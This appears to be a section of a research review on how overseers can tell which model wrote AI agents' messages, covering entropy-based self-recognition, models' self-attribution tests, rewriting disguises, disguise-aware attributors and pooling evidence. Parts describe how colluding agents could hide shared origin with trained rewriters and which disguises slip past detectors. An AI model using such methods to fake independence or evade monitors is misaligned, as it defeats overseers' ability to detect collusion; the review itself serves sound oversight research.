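Different models given the same role can still be told apart. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) gave several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large, identical instructions for analysing political statements and removed their names from the results. A small network trained on such analyses to identify which model wrote each one scored a macro-F1 of 0.978 on statements it had not seen. The texts all came from one system and one kind of task, which probably made attribution easier.

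### How a model reads its own text

An overseer with access to a model's weights can also measure how the model responds to a text. One such measure is entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and p is the probability of each. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one token has probability 1, 0.69 when the probability is split equally between two tokens, and 2.30 when it is split equally among ten. Surprise is −log p for the token that actually comes next, and entropy is the average surprise expected under the model's probabilities.

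*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models are less uncertain when they read their own writing. Assistant-trained versions of five models (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B) answered the same 20 prompts. Each model then processed all five sets of answers, and the researchers recorded its average entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers had just been more predictable, the other models would have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers too.

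The effect grew with model size. It was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion weights, increased at about 8 and 30 billion, and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. It also depends on training as an assistant. The base version of Llama, which had only learned to predict text, had nearly the same entropy on Llama's answers as on other models' answers. OLMo-3, an open model, has public versions from each stage of training, so the effect can be traced through them. After training on example conversations, OLMo-3 had lower entropy on its own text only when that text was in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended the effect to text elsewhere, and reinforcement learning widened the entropy gap.

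When G. and Lindsey instructed all five models to write and read as a pirate, then as a scientist, each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text. For example, Llama had lower entropy on its own pirate text than on Qwen's, and the reverse was true for Qwen.

In another experiment, Llama wrote texts under eight personas and then read them under each persona. Entropy was lowest when the reading and writing personas matched, especially when both were the default Assistant, the character that a model plays without special instructions. Entropy therefore reflects both the model's weights and its instructions, and a text can look less familiar to a model just because the model is reading it under a different persona from the one used to write it.

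"Own text" here means text written by the same model. A second copy with the same context would have the same entropy on the text as the copy that wrote it, so the effect could help link copies but not distinguish between them.

### What the weights offer an overseer

An overseer with a model's weights can test whether that model wrote two agents' messages, even if the agents have very different voices. The overseer runs each message through the model under that agent's own instructions and checks whether the model predicts it unusually well, compared with messages that other models wrote for the same task. If the overseer also has both agents' full contexts, they can estimate which agent wrote a disputed message by calculating the log-likelihood ratio of the message under the two contexts.

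G. and Lindsey report averages over 20 prompts but give no false-positive rate for single texts. A text can also have low entropy because the model has memorised it, as with a famous passage. An overseer who doesn't know the instructions would have to try several plausible personas, which makes it more likely that an unrelated text fits one of them by chance.

*LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) shows that detecting model-written text by its perplexity can depend on having the prompt. Four small models summarised BBC news articles in a sentence or two, and the researchers tried to separate these summaries from the BBC's own using perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity gave an AUROC of 0.99 with the original prompt in the context, but 0.48 without it, no better than guessing. An activation probe scored above 0.99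 with or without the prompt.

That probe only had to distinguish a model's writing from that of human journalists. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also compared models with each other. Using Qwen3-8B's internal states, its method distinguished Qwen's texts from human ones with 99.5% accuracy and from ChatGPT's with 94%, but from Llama-3.1-8B's with only 66%. Using Llama's internal states, it distinguished Llama's texts from Qwen's with 63% accuracy. Access to internal states clearly helps, but similar models remain hard to tell apart.

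An operator can also deliberately make identical copies distinguishable. Ardoin and colleagues took two copies of Llama-3.1-8B and added a different random vector to each one's internal states as it wrote. A classifier reading the model's activations could then almost always identify the right copy, but it did worse as the number of copies grew.

### The default Assistant as a reference point

The entropy experiments did not test how a model answers when asked whether it wrote a text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-70B. The model first summarised 30 news articles in one sentence each under 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. It then judged whether it had written each summary, under each of the same personas and as the default Assistant. If the question is about which weights produced the text, the correct answer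 was always "yes", because the same weights produced every summary.

The model's answers depended on its persona. As the default Assistant, it gave an average probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 that it had written the pirate's. When it judged summaries under the same persona that had written them, the average was 0.78. Other combinations were lopsided. As the pirate, the model gave a probability of 0.97 that it had written the dragon's summaries, but as the dragon it gave only 0.30 for the pirate's.

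For the default Assistant, entropy explains much of the pattern. The more uncertain the Assistant was on a persona's text, compared with the persona itself, the less often it claimed that text (a correlation of −0.81). For distinctive personas such as the pirate, a different comparison worked better:

entropy of the Assistant on the text − entropy of the judging persona on the text

The pirate persona tended to claim text as its own when the text was more predictable to a pirate than to the Assistant, regardless of who had written it. G. also tried 22 other personas as the reference in place of the Assistant. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant was among the three best references.

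G. speculates that the model may be doing something like a likelihood-ratio test, comparing "I wrote this" with "the Assistant wrote this" as the standard alternative. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model. A rule for predicting answers from the two entropy measures reached a correlation of only 0.47 with the answers of personas excluded from the fitting, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The default Assistant also claimed to have written summaries by the base version of Llama about as readily as it claimed its own.

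An overseer therefore can't rely on one copy to identify another's writing. A copy in the default persona would deny writing most of what a copy in a pirate persona wrote, but that denial would not be evidence that the two run on different models.

### Asking a model which text is its own

Studies disagree on whether models can identify their own text without extra training. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found almost no such ability in ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Kimi K2. When the models chose a text's author from a list of all ten, they were right about 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those families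 had written only 40% of the texts. In written reasoning Bai and colleagues examined, models often associated good writing with those families. GPT-5 once ruled out GPT-5 as the author, saying it had not been released yet.

In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) ran a more controlled test with computer code. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved programming problems, then judged whether individual solutions were their own, as a third of them were. Plain accuracy is misleading because a model that always answers "no" is right two-thirds of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model says "yes" to its own solutions and how often it says "no" to others. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

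Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% across the five models and three sets of problems. The models differed mainly in how often they answered "yes". GPT-5 never did so in 1,668 cases and sometimes replied that it could not know, while Grok and Gemini answered "yes" in most cases.

When models had to pick their own solution from a pair, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how often their own solution was the longer one, over 14 combinations of judge and opponent. GPT-5 picked its own solution over Grok's 81.9% of the time. This may reflect length rather than recognition, because GPT-5's solutions averaged 18 lines and Grok's averaged 7, and a rule that always chose the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time. Claude Haiku picked its own solution over GPT-5's only 31.5% of the time, so it mostly claimed GPT-5's longer and better-documented code.

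To remove such cues, the researchers stripped comments and other documentation from the code, standardised its layout and replaced the local names. The programs passed the same tests as before. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell to 45.2%, and ten of twelve repeated tests gave results between 44% and 58%, none of them statistically distinguishable from chance. The other two still followed a difference in length that the cleaning had left. Yet a simple trained classifier could still pick out GPT-5's solutions 93% to 96% of the time, and it scored 58% to 83% on the other pairs. Most of the cleaned code still showed who wrote it, but the models did not use that information when asked. (A modest ability could have escaped notice, since the uncertainty on these results extends up to 14 points from chance.)

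Models also make systematic mistakes about each other. When asked which of two solutions Claude Opus 4.6 had written, GPT-5.3-Codex was right only 7.8% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so it could evidently distinguish the solutions, but it attributed the documented one to Claude. That would usually have been right for Claude Haiku 4.5, which documents almost all its solutions, but Opus 4.6 documented only 7 of 257. Barkhordar and Thapa suggest that GPT-5.3-Codex either had a stereotype of Claude or attributed the more polished code to the model it considered stronger.

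St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies. They tested 21 models on summaries, conversation, safety questions and code, and found that how accurately models recognised their own text depended heavily on the format and the task. Models did better when comparing two texts than when judging one. They also tended to identify whichever text they rated higher as their own, so strong models appeared to recognise their own writing when the other text was weak.

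To separate this from recognition, St. Amand and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy against an opponent with an equal rating in a public ranking based on people's votes. Average accuracy was 60% with two texts and 54% with one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75% with two texts but only 51% with one, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 72% and 62%. These results are evidence of a real ability in some models, but the researchers did not control for length, which had a large effect in Barkhordar and Thapa's tests.

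More capable models may do better. In St. Amand and colleagues' tests with two texts, accuracy rose with a model's rating on all four tasks. Dietrich asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which of four models wrote each political analysis, and it was right 70% of the time, against 25% by chance. But it identified 97% of Gemini's texts and only 79% of its own, so its accuracy reflected a general skill at telling models apart more than a special ability to recognise its own writing. None of these tests includes a model as recent as the Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol that Tian used, and a low score for GPT-5 is weak evidence about its successors.

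### Why the answers miss what the measurements show

A model's uncertainty (entropy) can be lower on its own text even if the model has no idea who wrote it, because familiar word choices are easier to predict. To answer "Did you write this?", the model must also connect that familiarity with authorship, know roughly what its own writing looks like from outside, and be willing to claim it. It can fail at any of these steps. GPT-5 never answers "yes", which is a failure of willingness and doesn't show whether its internal states distinguish the texts.

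Zhou and colleagues found this gap in three small models, whose internal states contained information about who wrote a text that their answers didn't reflect. When asked yes-or-no questions about the authorship of single texts, the models were right 39% to 49% of the time on average. When the researchers worked out the author from a model's internal states and then edited those states to produce the corresponding answer, accuracy rose to between 66% and 88%.

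Labelled examples can help a model identify which model wrote a text, but they are not enough for every model. When Dietrich gave 40 labelled texts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 before asking it to name authors, its accuracy rose from 70% to 99.6%. The examples would have shown it how each model writes in this task. Llama-3.3-70B reached only 39% with the same help.

G. and Lindsey found that a model can also use a different mechanism when it says whether it wrote a text. They asked Llama-3.1-70B an open question, such as one inviting it to discuss any food, and sometimes inserted the first words of its answer. The model could often report the insertion afterwards. The researchers then replaced its stored representation of the question with that of a question about the inserted topic. The model stopped reporting the insertion, apparently because the inserted words now matched what it was going to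 say. Changing only the part of the representation associated with entropy and surprise had no effect, while changing everything else had the full effect.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes models checking text against their earlier intentions. This check is useful within one conversation, but a copy reading a message from another session has no stored intention to compare it with. It has to judge from the text alone, which is the harder task in all these studies.

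The two kinds of recognition are probably not entirely separate. In G.'s experiments with summaries, artificially shifting the model's internal states along a direction associated with entropy changed its average probability of claiming to have written a text from about 0.99 to about 0.05, whether the model or a person had written it. Entropy-related states can therefore influence what the model says about authorship, even though its judgement about inserted words did not rely on them.

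A copy may treat another copy's work differently even if it cannot say that a copy wrote it. G. and Lindsey cite a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues in which models acting as judges favoured text they found predictable, regardless of who wrote it. One copy's text is likely to be predictable to another, so a reviewer could be lenient towards it without recognising its source. Barkhordar and Thapa looked for such favouritism in code and found one clear case, in which Claude Haiku preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek chose Haiku's about 64% of the time. Much of this was a preference for documentation, and it disappeared once the code had been cleaned.

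Training can strengthen both a model's ability to recognise its own text and its tendency to favour it. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to identify their own text in one format, and the skill generally carried over to other formats and tasks. Two of the models then ranked their own answers higher when they judged a standard set of responses. When the researchers trained these two to identify another model's text as their own, they favoured that model's answers instead. A developer could therefore unintentionally produce a biased reviewer by training a model on a related task.

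## What rewriting does to attribution, and the traces it leaves

Neither personas nor the paraphrases in Modarres and colleagues' study were meant to hide a model. Most experiments on deliberate disguise use human authors, so their results may not apply to copies of a model.

### The demands on a disguise

A disguise has to mislead the attributor, keep the meaning of the text and read naturally. *A Girl Has A Name* (Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2020) treats reading naturally as a matter of stealth. Stealth matters because an analyst who notices signs of rewriting can switch to methods designed for rewritten text.

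A rewrite meant to disguise its writer has to hide the writer's habits, keep the meaning and still read naturally. These demands conflict because the same words carry both the message and the habits. An agent's report of a failed payment is useless without the amount, the account and the error, so any rewrite has to keep them. Many of the remaining words hold the grammar together, so changing a lot of them tends to produce stiff or slightly wrong sentences, while changing only a few leaves the habits in place.

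Mahmood and colleagues ran 49 short academic texts and 200 blog posts through three automatic disguises, which produced 127 altered academic texts and 571 altered posts. Only 59 of the altered academic texts and 184 of the altered posts got past a standard attributor. The researchers suspected that these were also the least fluent, because a change had to be fairly large to cross the attributor's threshold.

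*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) shows the conflict more directly with text spinners, programs that swap words for synonyms. One spinner replaced 12.6% of the words at its default setting and 19.4% at a stronger one. Plagiarism software that searches for identical passages got worse at finding the source as more words were replaced. But classifiers trained to recognise spun text did better at the stronger setting, because it left more altered words to detect.

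### Easy and hard authors

How much harder a rewrite makes attribution depends heavily on who wrote the text. In *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025) studied 25 people: ten Yelp business reviewers, ten IMDb film reviewers and five bloggers. For each person, they trained verifiers to decide whether that person had written a given text. They then had GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B paraphrase the test texts to hide the author.

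The best verifier, a neural network called BERT, had an average F1 of 0.94 on the original texts. On GPT-4's rewrites this fell to 0.63, and on Llama's to 0.50. (Unlike an AUROC of 0.5, an F1 of 0.50 does not mean guessing.)

The averages describe few of the 25 people well. For one film reviewer, the BERT verifier's score fell from 0.98 to about 0.85 after rewriting by either model. For another, it fell from 0.99 to 0.02 after Llama's rewriting and to 0.01 after GPT-4's. Shokri and colleagues call the effect bimodal, meaning that authors fall into two groups, those the rewriting hides well and those it hardly hides. They checked this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from having a single peak. The test supports two groups for Llama, though only just with the BERT verifier (p = 0.05). It gives no good evidence of two groups for GPT-4 (p = 0.27 and 0.57).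 GPT-4's effect varies a lot from person to person, but 25 people are too few to say that they form two distinct groups.

Shokri and colleagues point out that Llama, the smaller model, may have changed the style more at the expense of the content. That could explain why it hid people's identities better, but the study did not measure how well the rewrites kept the meaning.

It is less clear why some people stay recognisable. One likely reason is that the verifiers process the raw text, including its subject matter. If a reviewer often writes about silent comedies, a paraphrase that has to keep the meaning will still mention those films. The verifiers would then be relying on the reviewer's interests as much as on style.

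Language models, like human authors, differ in how easily their writing can be disguised. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2025) tested a classifier for text by language models against two automatic disguises, and found that the loss of accuracy depended on which model had written the text. An overseer who has measured how well attribution survives rewriting for one model should therefore not assume that the result holds for another. Copies of a model share the same weights, so if one copy's writing is easy to disguise, the other copies' writing probably is too.

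### Imitating a particular person

Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists later found that his had a different grammatical function from hers.

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, recount this case and ask whether a language model does any better. They gave GPT-4o samples of a target person's writing and a text by somebody else, and prompted it to rewrite that text as the target would have written it. The targets came from three collections: emails by employees of the energy company Enron; text messages and online chats; and British tweets from 2014. These were private people writing everyday messages, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have learned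 their styles in training, though it might have learned a famous novelist's.

The study compared four ways of prompting. The simplest was a one-sentence request. In another, GPT-4o first wrote its own detailed instructions for imitating the person. A third told it to act as an expert mimic and listed linguistic features to watch. The most elaborate had it draft several plans and versions, and vote on the best.

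Zeng and Nini then used six verification methods to test whether the target had written each result. They converted every score into a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive when the evidence favours the target as the author and negative when it favours someone else. For the three methods that do not use neural networks, they first replaced most content words with their parts of speech, so that a shared topic would not be mistaken for evidence of a shared author.

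| Method | What it uses | Verdict on the impersonations |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram tracing | Runs of nine characters that both texts contain | Mostly rejected |
| Ranking-Based Impostors | Whether the target's texts are closer than those of other people | Mostly rejected, a little less reliably than real texts by others |
| LambdaG | Sequences of function words and grammatical labels | Mostly rejected, a little less reliably than real texts by others |
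| AdHominem | A neural network reading characters, words and sentences | Often inconclusive |
| LUAR | A neural network trained to group texts by author | Rejected more reliably than real texts by others |
| STAR | A neural network trained to recognise style | Firmly rejected, more reliably than real texts by others |

No prompting method was consistently best. The elaborate procedure with plans and votes did not reliably beat the one-sentence request. The kind of text mattered more, as the verifiers were most confident about the tweets and least about the emails.

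Surprisingly, LUAR and STAR rejected GPT-4o's imitations more often than genuine texts by other people, even though a text written to resemble the target's writing ought to be harder to reject. The largest gap was on the Enron emails, where LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations than for genuine emails by others. This gap partly reflects LUAR's poor performance on the genuine emails. Because no method can reject more than 100% of texts, LUAR must have correctly rejected at most 59% of the genuine emails by others (100 divided by 1.69).

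### Why the imitations stood out

Zeng and Nini attribute this to people repeating themselves more than GPT-4o does. They compared texts of equal length on three measures of lexical diversity. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. For example, "the dog saw the cat" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.8. Entropy is higher when the different words in a text appear more equally often. (Here entropy is a property of the text, not of a model reading it.) The third measure is compressed size. A file-compression program stores a repeated phrase only once, so repetitive text shrinks more. GPT-4o's imitations were more diverse than the target's own writing on all three measures in all three collections.

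Varied phrasing would directly affect n-gram tracing, which looks for runs of characters that occur in both texts. Someone who habitually writes "let me know if you have any questions" produces the same runs each time, but GPT-4o varies the phrase, so the matches disappear. It is hard to tell what the LUAR and STAR networks respond to, so the researchers can only guess why they reject imitations. The researchers suggest that the networks may partly be detecting machine writing, and rejecting an imitation because it does not look like any person's text.

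The explanation is plausible but untested. The study did not check whether the verifiers would accept GPT-4o's text if it were made more repetitive, and it left the settings that control the randomness of word choice at their defaults. The imitations in each collection were also all rewrites of one source text, so some of the extra diversity may come from that text.

PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, a shared task in which research teams test their systems on the same data, offers some support for the guess about machine writing. The task was to distinguish human texts from those of models instructed to mimic a specific human author. On the organisers' validation data, a simple classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.996. A classifier based only on compression, which comes closest to testing repetition alone, reached 0.786. Models imitating a person evidently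 still produced text with plenty of detectable signs of machine writing, and a lack of repetition accounted for only some of them. The validation texts were similar to the training data, so these results do not show how well the classifiers would work on an unfamiliar disguise.

Results from other studies are more mixed. Zeng and Nini cite one in which ChatGPT, asked to imitate product reviewers, fell back on its own exaggerated vocabulary. They also cite Jemama and Kumar, who found that models given a few examples could imitate the style of academic essays. Success seems to depend on the kind of writing and on how strict the test is. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and the experiment covers what the researchers call entry-level attempts, which use prompting alone, with no feedback from the verifiers.

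If an impersonation fails because a verifier classifies a text as not written by the employee named in its signature, the overseer knows that something is wrong with the signature but not which person or model wrote the text.

### A trained rewriter and a different kind of target

Yuan, Chen and colleagues reported in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (September 2026) that a rewriter trained to shift attribution from one language model to another chosen model succeeded in 47% to 70% of cases, depending on the kind of text.

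This is consistent with Zeng and Nini's result. GPT-4o was given a request and some examples and never learned whether an attempt had succeeded, while a trained rewriter has learned from many attempts which changes work. This training seems to explain much of the gap, since in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, text from the best prompt-based method was attributed to the chosen model only about a third of the time.

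Models are also easier to imitate than people, because a model can generate any amount of text to learn from, while a habit that identifies a person may appear only a few times in their known writing. A model imitating another model also doesn't have to reproduce the repetitiveness of human writing.

Yuan and colleagues also set a lower standard for success. Their classifiers assigned each text to one of four models, so a rewrite only had to resemble the target more than it resembled the other three. Zeng and Nini's verifiers could reject a text as not fitting the target. When Yuan and colleagues added a fifth model to the list, success on news summaries fell from 70% to between 41% and 48%, although a rewriter could presumably learn to handle a longer list. One of the four target models was also much harder to imitate than the rest, and imitations of it on scientific papers almost always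 failed.

Suppose an overseer wants two independent reviewers, and a classifier labels one agent's text "Claude" and the other's "Gemini". If nobody has tried to interfere, the labels are fairly good evidence that the agents run on different models. They are much weaker evidence if someone had both a reason to fake independence and the means to train a rewriter. An agent that has only been told to sound different is closer to the case of GPT-4o, so its text deserves less suspicion.

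### Signs of the disguise itself

An overseer can also look for signs of rewriting instead of trying to identify the author. Mahmood and colleagues did this in 2020 by measuring how smoothly a text reads. They used the language models GPT-2 and BERT to estimate how probable each word was in its context, then trained classifiers to separate disguised texts from originals by the share of words in each probability range. Disguise methods at the time applied fixed rules or replaced words one by one, and a replacement that is slightly wrong for its context gets a low probability. Enough of these replacements reveal the rewriting, even if each would pass as an ordinary mistake.

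The best of 160 versions of this detector had an average F1 of 0.87. Choosing the best of so many versions probably inflates that score a little, but the proportion of disguised texts matters more. About 12% of Mahmood and colleagues' test texts were disguised. If the detector's misses and false alarms were equal in number, it found 87% of the disguised texts and wrongly flagged just under 2% of the originals. At those rates, if only 1% of the texts an overseer sees were disguised, the detector would correctly flag 87 of every 10,000 texts and wrongly flag about 180, so two in three flags would be false.

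Clumsiness is also an unreliable sign of disguise today, because language models rewrite fluently. But rewriting replaces some of the author's habits with the rewriter's. Shokri and colleagues cite Tripto and others (2023), who passed texts through a series of language models and found that each model imposed its distinctive style on what it paraphrased.

A copy that tries to disguise its own text rewrites it with the same weights that wrote the original, so apart from whatever its instructions change, it puts back the preferences that the disguise was meant to remove. How much it puts back is an open question. G. and Lindsey found that models had lower entropy on their own text even when they wrote as pirates, which suggests that it could be a fair amount.

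Using a different model as the rewriter avoids this but creates another confusion. If agents running on Claude and GPT both send their messages through the same editing model, their texts will share features of that model's style. An overseer who compared the finished messages could wrongly conclude that the two agents run on one model, or could correctly detect a common origin without realizing that it is the editing model.

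### Attributors that expect a disguise

The verifiers in Shokri and colleagues' study were trained only on unaltered text, so the study shows how disguise affects an unprepared analyst. An analyst who expects disguise can also train a verifier on disguised text.

Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, tested an attributor on posts by 15 bloggers. It named the right blogger for about 76.7% of unaltered posts, compared with 6.7% by chance. They disguised the posts with two programs. One simplifies sentences by fixed rules, and the other searches for word changes that make a correct attribution less likely. The table shows how often the attributor was still right about the disguised posts.

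| Attributor's training texts | Disguised by rules | Disguised by search |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Texts disguised by both programs | 63.9 | 69.0 |
| Texts disguised by the same program | 68.6 | 75.7 |

Before the extra training, the two disguises lowered attribution accuracy by 26 and 32 percentage points. An attributor trained on the right disguise was on average within 5 points of its original accuracy, and one given only the information that the disguise was one of two was within about 10.

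This works because a disguise usually changes everyone's text in much the same way. If a program expands every contraction, it erases the difference between a blogger who writes "don't" and one who writes "do not", but if one of them writes longer sentences, that difference remains. An attributor trained on the program's output learns to give no weight to contractions and more weight to sentence length. Sun and colleagues' classifier, which was trained on paraphrased answers, benefited in the same way.

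An analyst can also prepare for the wrong disguise. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, an attributor lost up to 20 points when it was trained on one disguising program's output and tested on the other's, or when it was trained to expect disguise and the text had none. An attributor not trained for disguise lost up to 32. So when disguise is a real possibility, preparing for the wrong form seems no worse than ignoring it, at least in this small test with two known programs.

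*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes more recent evidence from PAN's 2025 shared task. Twenty-four teams entered detectors that had to decide whether a person or a model had written each text. The organisers had 14 models write essays and continue old novels in prescribed styles, sometimes with explicit instructions to mask their own style. They also altered some texts in ways that the teams did not know about beforehand. These disguises are close to those an AI agent could use, though the detectors' answers would not help an overseer of agents, who already knows that models wrote most of what the agents send.

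Most of the detectors did poorly, and only eight beat a simple classifier based on word frequencies. Macko's detector won by a wide margin, missing 1.8% of the machine texts and wrongly flagging 0.6% of the human ones. Macko had disguised part of the training text, as Zhai and colleagues did, and had chosen the final version of the detector by its performance on texts from outside the competition. The training used only one simple kind of disguise, yet nearly all the other kinds in the test had no effect on the detector. This is a better result than the 2022 findings suggested, although telling machine text from human text is easier than identifying which of 15 bloggers wrote a text.

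The exception was heavy paraphrasing by a separate program, which caused the winner to miss 42% of the texts. But the program also ruined many of them with long strings of blank space and punctuation, and sometimes what looked like random words, even after the organisers had tried to clean up its output. Anyone reading those texts would notice that something was wrong, so this kind of disguise would be more worrying in a channel that only machines read.

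An overseer who can query the candidate models can prepare better than Zhai and colleagues could. The overseer can have the models' answers rewritten in several ways and train an attributor on the results. To do this, the overseer has to guess what form the disguise takes, but the guess does not have to be exact.

### Why a disguise can work on one attributor and not on another

An attributor sees only the features that it measures, and weighs them as its training has taught it. Suppose that two attributors use the same two features, each with a value of 1 in model A's usual writing, and attribute a text to A when the score is above 2:

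attributor 1: 3x₁ + x₂

attributor 2: x₁ + 3x₂

A's usual text scores 4 with both attributors. If a rewrite removes the first habit, so that x₁ becomes 0, the text scores 1 with attributor 1 and 3 with attributor 2. Only attributor 1 makes a mistake. A rewrite that removes both habits would mislead both attributors, but it has to change more of the text, so it is more likely to damage the meaning and fluency. Real attributors use thousands of features, and the rewriter usually does not know which ones.

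Shokri and colleagues tested every rewrite with three verifiers. Two of these, logistic regression and XGBoost (a large set of decision trees), used the same list of stylistic counts but combined them differently. The third was BERT. The table gives F1 after GPT-4's rewriting for four of the 25 people, chosen as striking examples. Before the rewriting, all four scored at least 0.82 with every verifier.

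| Author | XGBoost | Logistic regression | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviewer A | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Yelp reviewer B | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Yelp reviewer C | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Film reviewer D | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The rewriting hid film reviewer A well from XGBoost, but logistic regression on the same counts still recognised most of A's texts. BERT was by far the best verifier for Yelp reviewer B and by far the worst for Yelp reviewer C. Only film reviewer D was well hidden from all three verifiers.

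The 2026 competition produced a similar pattern for machine text. *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026) reports that no disguise in a pool of 6,500 texts by Claude Opus got past both kinds of detector the team tested, because each kind caught the disguises that the other missed.

A detector that does better on ordinary text may not be harder to mislead. In PAN's 2025 task, the most effective disguises worked even better on the ten highest-ranked detectors than on the whole field. Bevendorff and colleagues suspect that these detectors had adapted too closely to their training texts. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes how this can happen, using a related task in which some features separated the text of particular models very clearly in training but never occurred in texts from another domain. Measures of vocabulary and compressibility kept working. The Writerslogic team therefore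 built its next detector only from features that apply to any text, accepting that they would look weaker in training.

Yuan and colleagues measured success with classifiers that their rewriter had never encountered, so their result is a reason not to count on this protection. However, those classifiers had all learned from the same four models' summaries, and each had to choose among the same four names. Attributors with similar training probably rely on similar features, so a disguise that works on one is more likely to work on the next. Using several attributors gives real protection only if they measure different things. An overseer who investigates whenever any one of them raises an alarm will also have to deal with the false alarms of all of them.

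A disguise meant to prevent one kind of identification may also fail to prevent another. PAN's 2025 test included 72 essays by people who had tried to hide their personal style. The detectors had no more trouble than usual recognising these as human, since the writers had only tried to stop sounding like themselves. Similarly, if two copies of a model write in very different voices, their texts may be hard to match with each other by layout or vocabulary, but each may still be easy to recognise as that model's work.

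### What a detected disguise does not tell

If agents A and B are equally likely to use a certain rewriter, finding its traces in a text doesn't help an overseer tell which of them wrote it. The traces are equally probable whichever agent is the author, so the log-likelihood ratio between them is 0, however certain the overseer is that the text was rewritten. Detecting the rewriting helps with attribution only indirectly, because the overseer then knows to use an attributor trained on disguised text. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, using such an attributor raised accuracy by 13 to 31 points.

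Another model may rewrite an agent's text for ordinary reasons, so rewriting doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive. A company may want all its letters in one house style, a customer may need a translation, or an editing tool may correct all outgoing text.

Current methods also have trouble separating harmless rewriting from disguise. In another part of PAN's 2025 task, 21 detectors had to sort texts into six categories of mixed human and machine writing, including human text that a model had polished and machine text that a model had rewritten to seem human. The best detector had an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.48 for the organisers' best baseline. That score is too low to support an accusation, though it does not show which categories the detectors confused most often.

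The more often honest agents rewrite their messages, the less suspicious rewriting should make an overseer. Suppose that 30% of honest agents' messages go through an editing model, and that colluding agents always use one. A colluding agent's message is then about 3.3 times as likely to show signs of editing as an honest agent's. Seeing those signs would raise an overseer's estimate of the chance of collusion from 1% to about 3%. If every message on the system goes through the same editor, the signs would not raise the estimate at all.

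## How evidence builds up over many texts

A single message from an agent is usually weak evidence of which model wrote it, and disguise makes it weaker. But agents write a lot, and an overseer who keeps their messages can combine hundreds of weak clues. How much this helps depends on whether the texts are independent evidence and how many agents the overseer has to compare.

### Adding up weak clues

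Mosteller and Wallace added log-likelihood ratios over the words of one paper, and an overseer can do the same over whole texts. If the texts are independent, the probability of seeing all of them is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log of final odds = log of starting odds + evidence from text 1 + evidence from text 2 + …

Suppose an overseer starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that two agents share a model, and that if they do, each text adds 0.5 nats of evidence on average. Half a nat multiplies the odds by only 1.65, which is too little to act on. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 means multiplying the starting odds by 100,000, which takes about 11.5 nats (the natural logarithm of 100,000). At 0.5 nats each, that is about 23 texts.

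The 0.5 nats is an average, and some texts will be evidence for the wrong conclusion. In the simplest textbook case, scores for guilty and innocent pairs follow bell curves of equal width, and evidence that averages 0.5 nats per text has a standard deviation of 1 nat. After 23 texts, the total falls between about 7 and 16 nats in two thirds of cases, so the final odds could easily be as low as 1 to 12 or as high as 1,200 to 1. An overseer who wants a 95% chance of reaching odds of 10 to 1 needs about 45 texts.

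The average gain per text is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, after two statisticians who described it in 1951. The definition in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback Leibler information* is the average of the log-likelihood ratio, taken over what happens when the first hypothesis is true. For a list of possible outcomes this is:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t))

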